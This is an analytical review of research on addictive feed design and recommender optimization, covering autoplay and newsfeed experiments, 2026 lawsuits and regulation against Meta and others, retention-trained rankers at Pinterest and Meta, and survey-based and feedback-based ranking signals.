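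Users keep scrolling partly because it is hard to notice that the rewards have stopped. If every swipe brought a good clip, a single bad one would clearly signal a change. If only one clip in five is good, any five in a row will all be bad about a third of the time. The user would have to see fourteen bad clips in a row before the chance of such a run fell below one in twenty. Someone with perfect self-control would face the same difficulty, so persistence alone is not evidence of impulsiveness.

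Researchers have tested the comparison on people less than its popularity suggests. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) remark that people often portray social media as a Skinner box, the cage used in such animal experiments, although evidence for this is scant. They applied models of reward learning to more than a million posts, treating likes as the reward for posting. Such an account requires only that people respond to how many likes they get, whereas the comparison with pigeons also requires that unpredictable rewards keep people engaged more effectively than the same number of predictable ones.

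An experiment in *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback* recruited people through Instagram and had them scroll through a mock feed and post memes. It compared memes that earn many likes with those that earn few, so it too is about the amount of reward. A direct test of variable rewards would give two groups the same number of likes, at regular intervals for one group and irregular intervals for the other. Both studies are also about posting, whereas much of the debate about feeds is about scrolling.

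*Algorithmic Addiction by Design* (Nie, 2025) cites brain scans with more activity in areas associated with addiction when people watched videos TikTok had chosen for them than when they watched unpersonalized videos. Those areas also respond to food, music and other things people enjoy, so the scans can't show whether the viewers would, on reflection, have wanted to watch the videos.

Notifications offer some indirect support for the comparison. In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues (2021) asked 120 American users of YouTube's mobile app what in the app made them feel more or less in control of their time. Notifications came up 15 times, and in about half of those answers users said they increased control. One person explained that alerts let them know exactly when a new video appeared, so they didn't need to keep checking. If unpredictability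 drives checking, accurate alerts should reduce it, but a handful of comments is weak evidence.

### Switching the features off

Schaffner, Stefanescu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 regular Netflix users for *Don't Let Netflix Drive the Bus* and found that the platform's features encouraged people to watch more than they had planned. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) measured the effect of one of these features by having half of 76 regular users in the United States turn autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. Participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix, including those for the six months before the study, and gave them to the researchers.

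After adjusting for each group's earlier viewing, people without autoplay watched 21 minutes less a day than the control group, and their average session was 17.6 minutes shorter. These are large effects, since participants had previously watched about 50 minutes a day in sessions of about 56 minutes. The pause between episodes grew by only 24 seconds. Pressing the button also helped some people keep count, including one participant who realized that having pressed it three times meant this was the third episode.

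The daily figure needs careful interpretation. Both groups watched more than usual during the study, perhaps because it put Netflix on their minds, and turning off autoplay made the increase smaller. The researchers compared the study period with 164 earlier periods of the same length to judge whether the effects could be chance, but the six months of earlier data contain only about sixteen periods that don't overlap. Some participants also played Netflix as background noise or to fall asleep, and the records don't show whether anyone was watching. Autoplay may therefore have added minutes that the viewer neither enjoyed nor regretted.

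The study measured these effects on time, but not whether people enjoyed their evenings more. The closest evidence of their preferences is what they planned to do next. About half of those who had turned autoplay off intended to turn it back on, mostly for convenience, while about a third intended to keep it off. They were choosing in advance, away from the moment of temptation, so their answers count as fairly considered. But some merely wanted their old setting back, and none knew how much autoplay had added to people's viewing.

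In *I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted*, Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues (2020) tested two changes to Facebook with 58 Oxford students, recruited by asking for people Facebook often distracted. One group had to type in why they were visiting, and a reminder of their answer popped up every few minutes. A second group had the newsfeed removed. A third, the placebo group, saw only a white background instead of a grey one. The changes lasted two weeks, and the researchers obtained usable laptop records from 47 students.

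With the reminders, median time on Facebook fell from 27 minutes a day to 15, and visits from 29 a day to 11. Visits stayed at about 10 a day in the two weeks after the reminders stopped. Without the newsfeed, students scrolled 73 per cent less, but their total time on Facebook didn't fall significantly, and some said they messaged people instead.

These comparisons set each group against its own earlier weeks, with about 15 students in each of the two treated groups, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with the placebo group would be. The records also cover only laptops, so some of the 12 minutes a day may have moved to phones. In the reminder group, 86 per cent said the change had affected how they used Facebook on their phones compared with their laptops, and some had started using their phones for the things the reminders interrupted.

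The students reported staying on task better, but many found the reminders annoying, and some without a newsfeed feared missing out. They were divided on whether the changes made them feel more in control. Scores on a scale of overuse fell in all three groups, including the one with the white background, so taking part in a study may be enough to make people feel better about their use.

Dong and colleagues describe a Twitter trial that compared two kinds of help in an app called Chirp. Filters for the feed, and a marker showing that the user had seen everything new, made people feel more in control. A usage dashboard and prompts to close the app did not. Time spent held steady in every version. The marker restores the end of the page that infinite scroll removed, and it seems to have helped people without making them leave sooner, a benefit that a regulator would miss by measuring only minutes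 saved.

### Whether automatic playing is the problem

The answers Lukoff and colleagues collected suggest that people object to something narrower than videos starting by themselves.

| Feature of the YouTube app | Times mentioned | Said it made them feel less in control |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 128 | 77% |
| Adverts | 55 | 98% |
| Playlists | 39 | 0% |
| Search | 36 | 33% |
| Subscriptions | 35 | 0% |
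| Autoplay | 32 | 87% |

Playlists also play one video after another automatically, but nobody named them as a reason for feeling less in control. The user has chosen the videos on a playlist, and people described the end of the list as a good place to stop. With autoplay, YouTube chooses the next video and there is always another. A ban on all automatic playback would therefore also remove it from playlists, where people like it.

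About half of people appreciated recommendations that matched their interests well, while about half said they ended up watching videos they hadn't planned to. Predicting more accurately what people will watch would not help the second group.

In follow-up sessions with 13 YouTube users, Lukoff and colleagues found that the same person could want different designs at different times. People wanted no recommendations when they had come for a recipe, but wanted YouTube to choose videos for them when they had come to relax. Dong and colleagues report that people felt more in control and more satisfied with SwitchTube, an app that let them choose between a focus mode and an explore mode, than with an interface built around recommendations.

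People can feel in control of their use when they have little control over it. Dong and colleagues cite work by Vaccaro and others in which feed controls increased people's sense of control even when the controls worked at random. Before the Netflix experiment, 95 per cent of participants felt in control of how long they spent there, but sessions shrank by nearly a third when they had to press a button. The experiments are therefore better evidence that these designs add time than that removing them makes people more satisfied.

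### The designs as the harm

Nie argues that companies deliberately build addictive features to keep their market dominance. Nie also argues that governments should make companies switch such features off by default, replace endless scrolling with pages, and promote chronological feeds. This is a position paper with no new data, and Nie concedes that it gives limited attention to users' agency. Juries, regulators and legislators have since moved in the same direction.

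The Los Angeles jury that heard Zuckerberg testify was the first to decide. In March 2026, it found Meta and Google negligent in designing Instagram and YouTube and in failing to warn young users. According to Computer Weekly's *What an LA County Court case means for the future*, the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay two-thirds. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Kaley's lawyers blamed features such as endless scrolling, constant notifications and algorithmic amplification rather than any particular post. That choice mattered because Section 230, an American law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but the trial judge held that it didn't cover claims about product design.

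Meta and Google are appealing. Kaley was the first of some 1,600 plaintiffs, so the outcome could shape a general settlement. In a separate action, 29 state attorneys general accuse Meta, TikTok and others of designing their services to addict teenagers. On 10 August a federal appeals court refused to halt that action, according to MediaPost's *Meta, TikTok Must Face States' 'Addiction' Claims, Appeals Court Says* (2026).

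On 10 July 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, that Meta had built Facebook and Instagram to be addictive. It told the company to disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, puts the largest possible fine at 6 per cent of worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion. Meta can respond before the Commission decides. The Commission is also reading the Act broadly, since the European Parliament complained in a report adopted in 2023, which Nie cites, that the Act did not address addictive design directly.

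California's SB 976 targets how platforms select content. It bars them from showing minors a feed built from their past behaviour unless a parent consents, and limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day. Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block the law, arguing that curating a feed is speech protected by the First Amendment. Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he held the companies were unlikely to win because a personalized feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He contrasted such a feed with a decision to ban posts about self-harm, which expresses a value.

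Comparing feeds to a mirror is awkward for both sides. If feeds reflect what teenagers want, it is harder to say that the feeds harm them, and Zuckerberg argued something close to this in Los Angeles. But ranking involves more choice than the comparison suggests. X decided to count a predicted reply ten times as much as a predicted like, and a different weight would have produced a different feed from the same user's behaviour. The companies could use that point on appeal, but it would also make them more plainly responsible for what their feeds do.

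### Objections from critics

In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick rejects the distinction between design and content that the Los Angeles case relied on. He argues that nobody would be addicted to an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and algorithm if every post showed paint drying, so the harm must come from the posts, which Section 230 covers. He quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who calls the line between design choices and editorial decisions illusory.

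The example shows that these features do nothing without appealing content, but they could still lengthen viewing when the content is appealing. Suppose autoplay raises the moreishness of a good drama from 0.8 to 0.9 and that of drying paint from 0.05 to 0.1. The drama viewer's overrun grows from four episodes to nine, while the paint viewer's stays close to zero. In the Netflix experiment, sessions differed by 17.6 minutes even though both groups chose from the same library.

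*WatchLens* (2026) tested the effect of video selection by changing only which videos the app offered beside the one playing, while keeping the interface, the pool of videos and the main feed constant. Sessions were longer when the offered videos were similar to the current one. Design and selection therefore both lengthen use, and each probably has a larger effect where the other is already strong.

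This answer does not resolve Masnick's legal worry. Every search engine ranks its results and every forum orders its posts, so if any choice about presentation can lead to a lawsuit, small sites may be unable to bear the risk. This worry applies more to negligence suits, in which a jury decides afterwards which designs were careless, than to rules that name a feature in advance. A company can comply with an order to turn autoplay off by default without guessing what a jury will think of the rest of its site.

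It is also hard to establish causation in a single case. Kaley claimed that the apps caused her anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia as a child. The Netflix and Facebook experiments involved adults, changed the apps for about two weeks, and did not measure illness. Even a good experiment on children would only estimate an average effect, and nobody can observe how Kaley would have fared without Instagram. A court still has to decide from documents and expert testimony, and one verdict is poor evidence about users in general. Some researchers also have a stake in these cases. Colin Gray, one of Dong's three co-authors, has done paid expert work in social media litigation, which the paper discloses.

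The companies can also argue that adults like autoplay, as did half of the Netflix participants who tried going without it. This is a strong argument against a ban but a weaker one against turning autoplay off by default, because anyone who wants it could turn it on. How much a default matters depends on how easily people can change it. At the time of the experiment, Netflix offered the setting only in a web browser, although 92 per cent of the participants watched on a smart TV. Before the experiment, all of them had autoplay on, even though 62 per cent had said they disliked content playing automatically.

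Teenagers may be even less likely to change a default. Dong and colleagues watched 11 teenagers aged 14 to 17 go through the settings of apps they already used, and the teenagers often left dense or unclear settings unchanged. The Netflix researchers suggest letting viewers decide how many episodes may play before autoplay stops for the night. Viewers could set this limit before the first episode, and people who want the convenience of autoplay would keep it.

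## Whether optimizing for long-term retention serves users

Many platforms also judge their recommenders by retention, meaning whether users come back over days, weeks or months, because features that prolong a session don't necessarily bring people back. Autoplay, for example, can keep someone watching Netflix longer in the evening but can't make them open it the next day. If people eventually leave a feed that makes them worse off, a company that trains its system on return visits will serve its users' considered interests even if it cares only about its own.

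### Why coming back may mean more than staying

Users have little reason to think about whether to watch the next clip, because it starts at once, but between visits they have time to notice how the last visit left them feeling. For example, a woman who watches until midnight might, at 11 pm, give the next day's tiredness only half the weight it deserves. By the following evening she has felt that tiredness, and remembering it can influence whether she opens the app.

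In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective system decides whether to start a visit, so a user's return, unlike a long session, shows that visits leave her better off on average. It doesn't show by how much. With the numbers used earlier, she returns as reliably to a feed worth 1 to her per visit as to one worth 10, and goes "cold turkey" only when the value drops below zero.

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta (2024) call this all-or-nothing choice unsatisfactory, because people can also visit more or less often as their satisfaction changes. They also doubt that every return is a considered decision, and class picking up a phone to check for notifications as an impulse. They therefore try to separate returns driven by impulse from those driven by value. Users of the one sec app often turned back when they had to wait a few seconds, which supports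 the view that some returns are impulsive.

### Visits that trigger further visits

In their model, each visit makes further visits more likely for a while. Statisticians call this a self-exciting process, or Hawkes process, and use the same mathematics for earthquakes and their aftershocks. In simplified notation, the rate at which a user opens the app at a given moment is

m + the sum, over all her past visits, of [a × f × e^(−f × s) + b × g × e^(−g × s)]

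Here *m* is the rate at which she would open the app anyway, and *s* is the time since the past visit. On average, that visit triggers *a* further visits through impulse and *b* because it was useful to her. The numbers *f* and *g* set how fast these two effects fade. Agarwal and colleagues assume that *f* is larger than *g*, so the impulsive effect fades faster. They reason that people get bored with a platform that offers only moreish content.

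Both a and b depend on the items the user saw. The model represents each item as a list of numbers and each user as two such lists, one for what she finds moreish and one for what she finds useful. The closer a session's average item is to the first list, the larger a is, and b depends on the second list in the same way. Neither can exceed 0.5, which keeps the number of visits from growing without limit.

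In their simulations f is 4, g is 1 and m is 0.3. If the unit of time is a day, the impulsive effect halves in about 4 hours and the lasting effect in about 17. After two days, 14 per cent of the lasting effect remains and almost none of the impulsive one. After an evening of watching celebrity quarrels, she might reopen the app twice before bed and then forget about it. After a good cooking lesson, she is a little more likely to come back over the next couple of days. By comparing when users return after many different sessions, a platform can work out which kinds of content produce a quick burst of returns and which produce returns spread over days.

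Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the pattern of a user's returns fits only one set of values for her tastes and the two rates of fading, and that standard estimates approach the true values as data accumulate. The proof uses an older result that a mixture of two exponential decays can be split into its parts in only one way. Once the platform has estimated what a user finds useful, it ranks items by that and ignores what she finds moreish.

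This is different from maximizing the number of visits. If a and b stay constant, the user makes m/(1 − a − b) visits a day in the long run, so a platform can bring her back more often by raising either a or b. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a company could increase its daily active users by making each session so tempting that people keep returning on impulse.

Some moreishness can do a user good, as with the funny presenter of science videos, so ignoring it altogether isn't always best for her. Suppose one feed has a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, while another has a = 0.4 and b = 0.4. She visits the first 0.75 times a day and the second 1.5 times. If every visit, including the extra ones, really is worth b to her, the first feed gives her 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 a day and the second 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

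### How much the proof needs

The proof requires that the content of a session doesn't depend on when the user visited before. Real feeds constantly break this condition. X, for example, removes posts a user has already seen, and recommenders generally learn from each visit what to show on the next. The two effects must also fade at different speeds, the platform must already have a good description of every item, and the user must have seen a wide enough variety of content.

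Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on artificial data generated from their own equation. One test used 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions for a single simulated user, or 280 years of use at ten visits a day. The researchers suggest that a platform could pool the records of people who behave alike, which would work to the extent that those people's tastes are alike. The estimates of the user's tastes were badly wrong when the impulsive and lasting effects faded equally fast, but improved sharply as the gap between the two speeds widened.

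In the simulation, ranking by estimated usefulness gave the user the highest possible value. Ranking by engagement, modelled as the sum of moreishness and usefulness, gave her only about half as much, even when the two tastes conflicted only slightly. The loss shrank as useful items became more common in the catalogue. Platforms with mostly useful items therefore have less need to rank by usefulness than platforms where most items are moreish but not useful.

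Agarwal and colleagues accept that some people may keep returning to a platform that doesn't serve their long-term goals. They still expect return visits to reflect those goals more often than clicks do, and cite a paper on Netflix's recommender and a study of clickbait as evidence that value and retention go together.

### How platforms train for returns

Platforms that optimize for retention mostly don't try to separate the reasons users return. Even the simpler task of predicting which recommendation will bring someone back is hard, because returns are rarer than clicks and happen hours or days later, after the user has seen many items that could have caused them.

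Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most total reward over time, seems well suited to optimizing for long-term retention, but it needs a reward for each action. In *PrefRec*, a paper written partly at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2022) explain why that reward is hard to supply. When a user starts visiting more often, the platform can't tell from its logs which video caused the change. Rewarding the system only at the end of each session gives it too little to learn from.

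One approach is to show a judge two users' histories and ask which is better. Researchers use many such answers to train a model that assigns a reward to every recommendation, so that the preferred history has the higher total. If the two histories' rewards total A and B, the estimated probability that the judge prefers the first is e^A/(e^A + e^B), which is 88 per cent for totals of 2 and 0. The recommender then learns from these rewards.

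Xue and colleagues describe their method as learning from human preferences, but those preferences come from a person or program that judges logs of users' behavior, not from the users themselves. The paper treats more frequent visits and more videos per visit as signs of satisfaction, so a woman whose late nights on the app increase from two a week to five would count as a success.

Other platforms look for proxies, which are behaviours during a visit that predict whether people will return. Pinterest, where people save pictures called Pins to their own collections, has published two detailed accounts of this work. In the later one, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had used the site on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 per cent of them went on to use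 it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers built roughly a thousand measures of behaviour on the day between these two periods and checked which ones predicted this change.

Raw counts of actions were misleading, because clicks and light browsing across many categories seemed to predict a return. When the researchers divided each person's actions by the number of Pins she had seen, and compared the result with her own recent habits, the same signals predicted that she would not become more active. Saving Pins and exploring a subject in depth predicted a return with either method. So retention corrects for one fault of clicks, since a click from someone flicking through hundreds of Pins means little.

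But Wang and colleagues also justify their proxies with a chain of associations that includes session length. People who open a Pin and save it see 7.8 more screens of content on average, compared with 4.45 for people who have just arrived on the home page. People with longer sessions return sooner, with a median difference of about 2.2 hours between sessions above and below five minutes. The researchers point out that this is not causal evidence. People who like Pinterest more will probably both stay longer and return sooner, and a user who stays longer than intended on Monday and again on Tuesday fits these associations equally well.

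In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) tried using a more deliberate action, returning to something one has saved. Users tapped about 9 per cent of their saved Pins within a week of saving them. People who returned sooner were also active on more days over the following month, though the researchers caution that these people may simply have been active already. The team trained the ranking model to predict whether a user would save a Pin and then return to it, and gave that prediction 1.27 times the weight of an ordinary save.

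### What happened at Pinterest

Both groups tested their changes on randomly chosen users. Wang and colleagues ran tests of about a month on the home page and counted a visit as successful if the person did something such as search, save or open a Pin. Jiang and colleagues tested their change on recommendations of related Pins for two months in 2025, with about 12 million people in each group.

| Signal added to the ranking | Change in visits or users | Change in total time spent |
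|---|---|---|
| Downloads and screenshots later in the session | +0.36% successful visits, +0.1% weekly users | +0.10% |
| Penalty for Pins that people close almost at once | +0.16% successful visits | +0.35% |
| Engagement with subjects new to the user | +0.1% successful visits | +0.15% |
| Returns to a saved Pin | +0.10% active users | +0.39% |

The effects are small, but a gain of 0.1 per cent across a service with more than 500 million users is about half a million people. The tests are good evidence that a platform can train its ranking to bring people back. However, total time rose in all four tests, and every outcome in the table measures use rather than whether people were glad to visit more often.

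Some of the changes probably did help users. After Pins that people close almost at once were penalized, users also hid and reported fewer Pins, as one would expect if the feed disappointed them less. But the first version of this change shows that a company can misread a test even when it is measuring returns. That version treated any Pin closed within a second as a bad sign, and the overall figures improved. Over a longer period, however, less frequent users became less active and returned less. Wang and colleagues then cut the threshold to half a second for those users, and returns rose among both frequent and less frequent users.

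Researchers also trained the system that ranks notifications to optimize for retention, and the number of weekly users rose by about 0.11 per cent. A visit prompted by a notification is weaker evidence of a considered decision than an unprompted one. Even if retention starts out as a fairly good measure of whether the platform serves users, it becomes a worse one once the company uses it to decide when to interrupt people.

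Jiang and colleagues found that people often save Pins about crafts, parenting and health but return to them less, and they note that these subjects need more practice in real life. When the ranking favoured Pins that people return to, people saved more about beauty, architecture and entertainment, and less about finance and health. Someone who saves an exercise routine, learns it and never looks at it again may have gained more than someone who checks the same photograph of a living room every day, but a ranking trained on returns would favour the photograph.

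### Rest that brings people back

A company that wants more visits may have a reason to offer less content. In the model of Saig and Rosenfeld, where rest restores a user's interest, suggesting a break on a share p of her visits makes the number of visits settle at

K/(1 − p) × (1 − R/(1 − p))

K is the rate at which her interest recovers, divided by the rate at which visits use it up. R is the rate at which her visiting would die away without good recommendations, divided by the pull of those recommendations. The number of visits is highest when p is 1 − 2R or, if R is above one half, when there are no breaks.

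Suppose K is 16 visits a week and R is 0.25. Without breaks she makes 16 × 0.75 = 12 visits a week, and with a break on half of her visits (p = 0.5) she makes 16. Her interest, on a scale from 0 to 1, settles at 0.5 instead of 0.25. But half of the 16 visits end in a suggestion to rest, so she sees content on 8 visits a week instead of 12. For any K and R, the number of visits with content is K × (1 − R/(1 − p)), which falls as p rises. Breaks can therefore make her visit more often but never see more content, so a company that earns money from adverts between videos would have little reason to offer them.

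The platform doesn't know K or R for each user. Saig and Rosenfeld propose that it try a few low break rates on small groups, use the results to predict how often each person would visit at each rate, and fit the curve to those predictions. They tested rates of 5, 10 and 15 per cent on simulated users, and the method produced 5.98 per cent more visits than offering no breaks. Picking the best of the tested rates for each user raised visits by only 2.05 per cent. A simpler rule, which suggests a break whenever someone's use passes a fixed limit, did nearly as well with the best possible limit, but a slightly lower limit did harm.

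Saig and Rosenfeld assume that long-term engagement and well-being are closely connected. This is plausible for someone who tires of a feed and wants to enjoy it again, but less so for someone who would like to visit less.

### When people return to something that does them little good

Habit can bring people back against their wishes. Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment implies that half of a habit fades in about 12 days, far longer than the hours or days over which impulse fades in the simulations by Agarwal and colleagues. A method that counts whatever fades slowly as value would therefore count habit as value. Agarwal and colleagues say they leave long-term addictive behaviour out of their model. This omission matters because a platform that trained its feed this way would learn to build habits while believing it was improving people's lives.

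People may also return because they misjudge what a visit will be like. A wholly naive user never quits, but few people are that naive. Suppose the user in the two-system model foresees three-quarters of her overrun, about the share of their temptation that Allcott and colleagues' participants foresaw. Her visits are worth 10 minus the overrun, so she ought to quit once it exceeds 10 items, but she keeps coming until it reaches a little over 13, when each visit leaves her about 3 worse off. Her returns therefore mislead the platform only when her overrun is between 10 and about 13 items. For people like her, misjudgment is a smaller problem than habit.

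A user with self-control problems could eventually learn from her mistakes, and her returns to the app would then be more informative. But the Pinterest tests lasted between three weeks and two months. Someone who takes a year to conclude that an app is bad for her would count as a satisfied user throughout such a test.

Finally, people return because their friends are there. Suppose that a user's messages are worth 4 to her on each visit, and a change in ranking lowers the value of the feed from 1 to −3. A visit is now worth 1 instead of 5, so she still comes. A randomized test would find no loss of users, because messages keep both groups coming back. This is plausible, since some of the Oxford students who lost Facebook's newsfeed turned to messages instead. Agarwal and colleagues treat each person's visits as independent of everyone else's, so their method can't account for the effect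 of friends. A later section covers whole groups that stay because nobody wants to leave alone.

### Three feeds with the same return rate

Agarwal and colleagues' equation shows how much can be learned from the timing of visits. Suppose three apps each have m = 0.3 and the fading rates from the simulations. One offers quiz clips, one teaches a language, and one is a game that people play daily, mainly out of habit. The values per visit are invented and represent what the user, on reflection, thinks a visit is worth.

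| App | Further visits through impulse (a) | Further visits through the lasting effect (b) | Visits in 30 days | Value of a visit | Value in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz clips | 0.4 | 0.1 | 18 | −0.5 | −9 |
| Language lessons | 0.1 | 0.4 | 18 | +2 | +36 |
| Habitual game | 0.1 | 0.4 | 18 | −1 | −18 |

A company that compared only the number of visits would rate the three apps equally. The timing of visits distinguishes the clips from the lessons, because in the six hours after a visit the clips trigger about 0.27 further visits on average and the lessons about 0.15. The lessons and the game have the same a and b, so their users return with the same frequency and timing, and a company could not tell the two apart with any amount of data on returns.

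Other data could help show whether users value their visits. The platform could ask a random sample of users the next morning whether the visit had been worth their time. It could let people choose at noon whether the app should open that evening, and count how many lock it. Players who dislike their habit should lock the game more often than learners lock the lessons, though players who are naive about their self-control problems may not bother. The platform could also add a wait of a few seconds before the app opens for some users, as the app one sec does, and count how many turn back. If far more people gave up on the game than on the lessons, many visits to the game probably began without much thought.

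In a longer test, researchers would pay randomly chosen users of each app to stay away for a month, and ask them at the start and the end how much they would need to be paid to stay away for another month. If users had been returning out of habit, that amount should fall a lot once the habit had faded. It might fall somewhat for the lessons too, because people forget what they enjoyed, so the difference between the two falls would be more informative than either one alone.

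## Ranking by signals of considered interest

A daily game and a language course can bring people back equally often, so a company has to find out some other way, most obviously by asking, which one its users are glad they opened. Many researchers now argue that a recommender should learn from what users endorse on reflection. Users might express this in a survey answer, by pressing a "see less often" button, or by writing a wish in their own words. Such signals are scarce, so a platform has to base a huge number of recommendations on a few considered judgements.

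### Predicting answers nobody gave

The most common method starts by asking a random sample of users about particular posts, for example whether a post was worth their time. The platform trains a model to predict the answers from data about the user, the post and the user's behavior. It then runs the model on every post it might show, including for people who have never seen a survey, and adds the predicted answer to the weighted sum alongside predicted likes and replies.

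*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used such surveys. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram have publicly described using them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a policy centre, nevertheless calls the use of surveys "far from pervasive", and the workshop probably attracted companies that were more interested in the subject than most.

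One platform at the workshop said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. This is weak, with the predictions accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation in answers, but even weak predictions are useful when a recommender chooses from a large pool. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, the tenth of posts with the highest predictions will average 0.35 standard deviations above the mean in people's real answers, or about the 64th percentile. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the predicted answer is only one term in the ranking.

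The wording of a survey question matters as much as the model. Cunningham and colleagues report that people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, because "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube therefore used a scale of mostly positive options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Platforms also get different answers when they ask whether someone likes a post and whether it is good for the world. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If a company tries several wordings and keeps the one that supports its plans, the results partly reflect its own judgement.

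*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which Meta asked people who had just been shown a video how likely they were to return to the app for more posts like it. Meta collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. These answers predicted whether people came back the next day better than answers about whether the video matched their interests or was worth their time. Meta then used a model of these answers in its ranking and reports gains in engagement, retention and content quality in a 14-day test.

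A question chosen because it predicts returns has the same weakness as returns. Someone who wishes she could give up her daily game would honestly say she is "very likely" to return to it. Meta's data suggest that this matters most for subjects such as celebrities and fashion, where people's answers about returning had an average correlation of 0.51 with their answers about whether videos were worth their time. For subjects such as learning and DIY, the correlation was 0.69.

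### Who answers, and when

People who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. Random sampling solves part of this problem. Meta's questions appeared whether or not the user had watched the video, whereas likes and comments come mostly from a small, very active group. But people could skip the question, so Bakhshi and colleagues gave more weight to answers from groups that seldom respond. If 4 per cent of heavy users and 1 per cent of light users answer, each light user's answer counts four times as much as a heavy user's.

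This corrects only for traits the platform records, such as age, region and past activity. Two people can match on all of these even though one is too absorbed in the feed to stop for a question. The models also predict better for some subjects than others, which platforms can address by collecting more answers where predictions are poor.

Timing is a bigger problem. Meta asks people about a video straight after they watch it, while they still remember it. It therefore asks the woman who watches until midnight at 11.40 pm, when she has just enjoyed the video and doesn't yet feel tired from staying up. She may also think each clip was worth a minute, although she would say in the morning that the whole hour was a mistake.

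Some platforms ask users about their last visit when they next open the app. This gives users time to reflect and covers the whole visit, but it doesn't show which clip caused any dissatisfaction, and it misses people who never come back. A platform could combine this survey with one about individual clips. Meta picked the question that best predicted next-day returns, and a platform could instead pick the question that best predicts what people say about the visit the next morning. It would then have an answer for each clip and some reason to think the answers reflect considered judgement.

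### Working out value from one trusted button

Few people press buttons such as "see less often", even though they are always available. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) use these rare presses to interpret users' other behaviour. They treat whether a user values a recommendation as a hidden yes-or-no variable, and choose one behaviour, the anchor, whose relationship to value they assume. In their test on Twitter's notifications, they assumed that users never press "See less often" on a notification they value.

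Suppose Twitter's algorithm sends 10,000 notifications and people click on 1,000 of them. (The numbers are invented, but they reproduce two of the real results.) The researchers assume that half of the notifications are worthless to the people who receive them. To estimate how often people click on worthless notifications, they use some that Twitter sent at random, all of which they assume were worthless. If people clicked on 7 per cent of the random ones, they presumably also clicked on 7 per cent of the 5,000 worthless ones, or 350. The other 650 clicks, or 65 per cent of the total, were on notifications people valued.

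Suppose people pressed "See less often" on 14 of the 1,000 notifications they clicked. All 14 must be among the 350 worthless ones, so people press the button on 4 per cent of the worthless notifications they click. If they press it at the same rate on the worthless notifications they reply to, but on only 0.28 per cent of all the notifications they reply to, then 0.28/4, or 7 per cent, of the notifications they reply to are worthless and the other 93 per cent are valuable.

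| Behaviour | Estimated chance that the user valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicking on it | 65% |
| Watching its video | 77% |
| Following its link | 84% |
| Replying | 93% |
| Lingering for more than 12 seconds | 95% |

Nobody had to set these numbers by hand, and the platform can re-estimate them when habits change. But they depend on the researchers' assumptions about how one behaviour leads to another. For example, people often click on a notification to see what it is before dismissing it. When the researchers left this out of the model, a click appeared to lower the chance that the user valued the notification from 50 to 32 per cent.

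The high estimate for replies is doubtful. The calculation assumes that, among people who click on a worthless notification, those who reply are as likely as the others to press "see less often". People who are busy arguing are probably less likely to press it, so the method would count the argument as something they value. Impulsive viewing causes the same problem if people seldom press "see less often" on clips they can't stop watching. The researchers checked that the estimates looked sensible but did not test whether ranking by them made users better off.

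Some evidence suggests that rare negative feedback is useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 Facebook analysis in which the company added a prediction of whether a user would dismiss a post. Survey answers about whether posts were worth people's time improved by 3.3 per cent, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10 per cent.

### How much each signal should count

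Once a platform has several signals, it has to weight them. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, model two producers competing for one user's attention, where one producer's item is better for her on reflection. The platform ranks the two items by a weighted sum of predicted behaviours, as X does. A behaviour is faithful to value if she is much more likely to do it with the better item than with the worse one. Each prediction also contains random error, or noise. The weights that most often put the better item first are

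weight of a signal ∝ its faithfulness / the variance of its noise

Suppose predicted survey answers have a faithfulness of 0.5 and a variance of 1 because the platform has few answers to learn from, while predicted likes have a faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 0.1. The formula gives the survey a weight of 0.5 and likes a weight of 2. These weights put the better item first 72 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent using likes alone and 64 per cent using the survey alone. Weighting the signals only by faithfulness would put the better item first 66 per cent of the time, which is worse than using likes alone. So a company that gives surveys less weight than likes isn't necessarily neglecting its users, although it could collect more answers to reduce the noise.

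Producers also try to game the signals, for instance with misleading headlines that attract clicks. In the model, both producers put in the same effort, so their efforts cancel out and the best weights for the user don't change. The producers waste less effort on signals that are hard to fake. These results assume that an item's value stays fixed. According to leaked Facebook documents, European political parties felt that a change in the ranking had forced them to be more negative. If producers respond like that, the weights also affect the quality of the items available to recommend.

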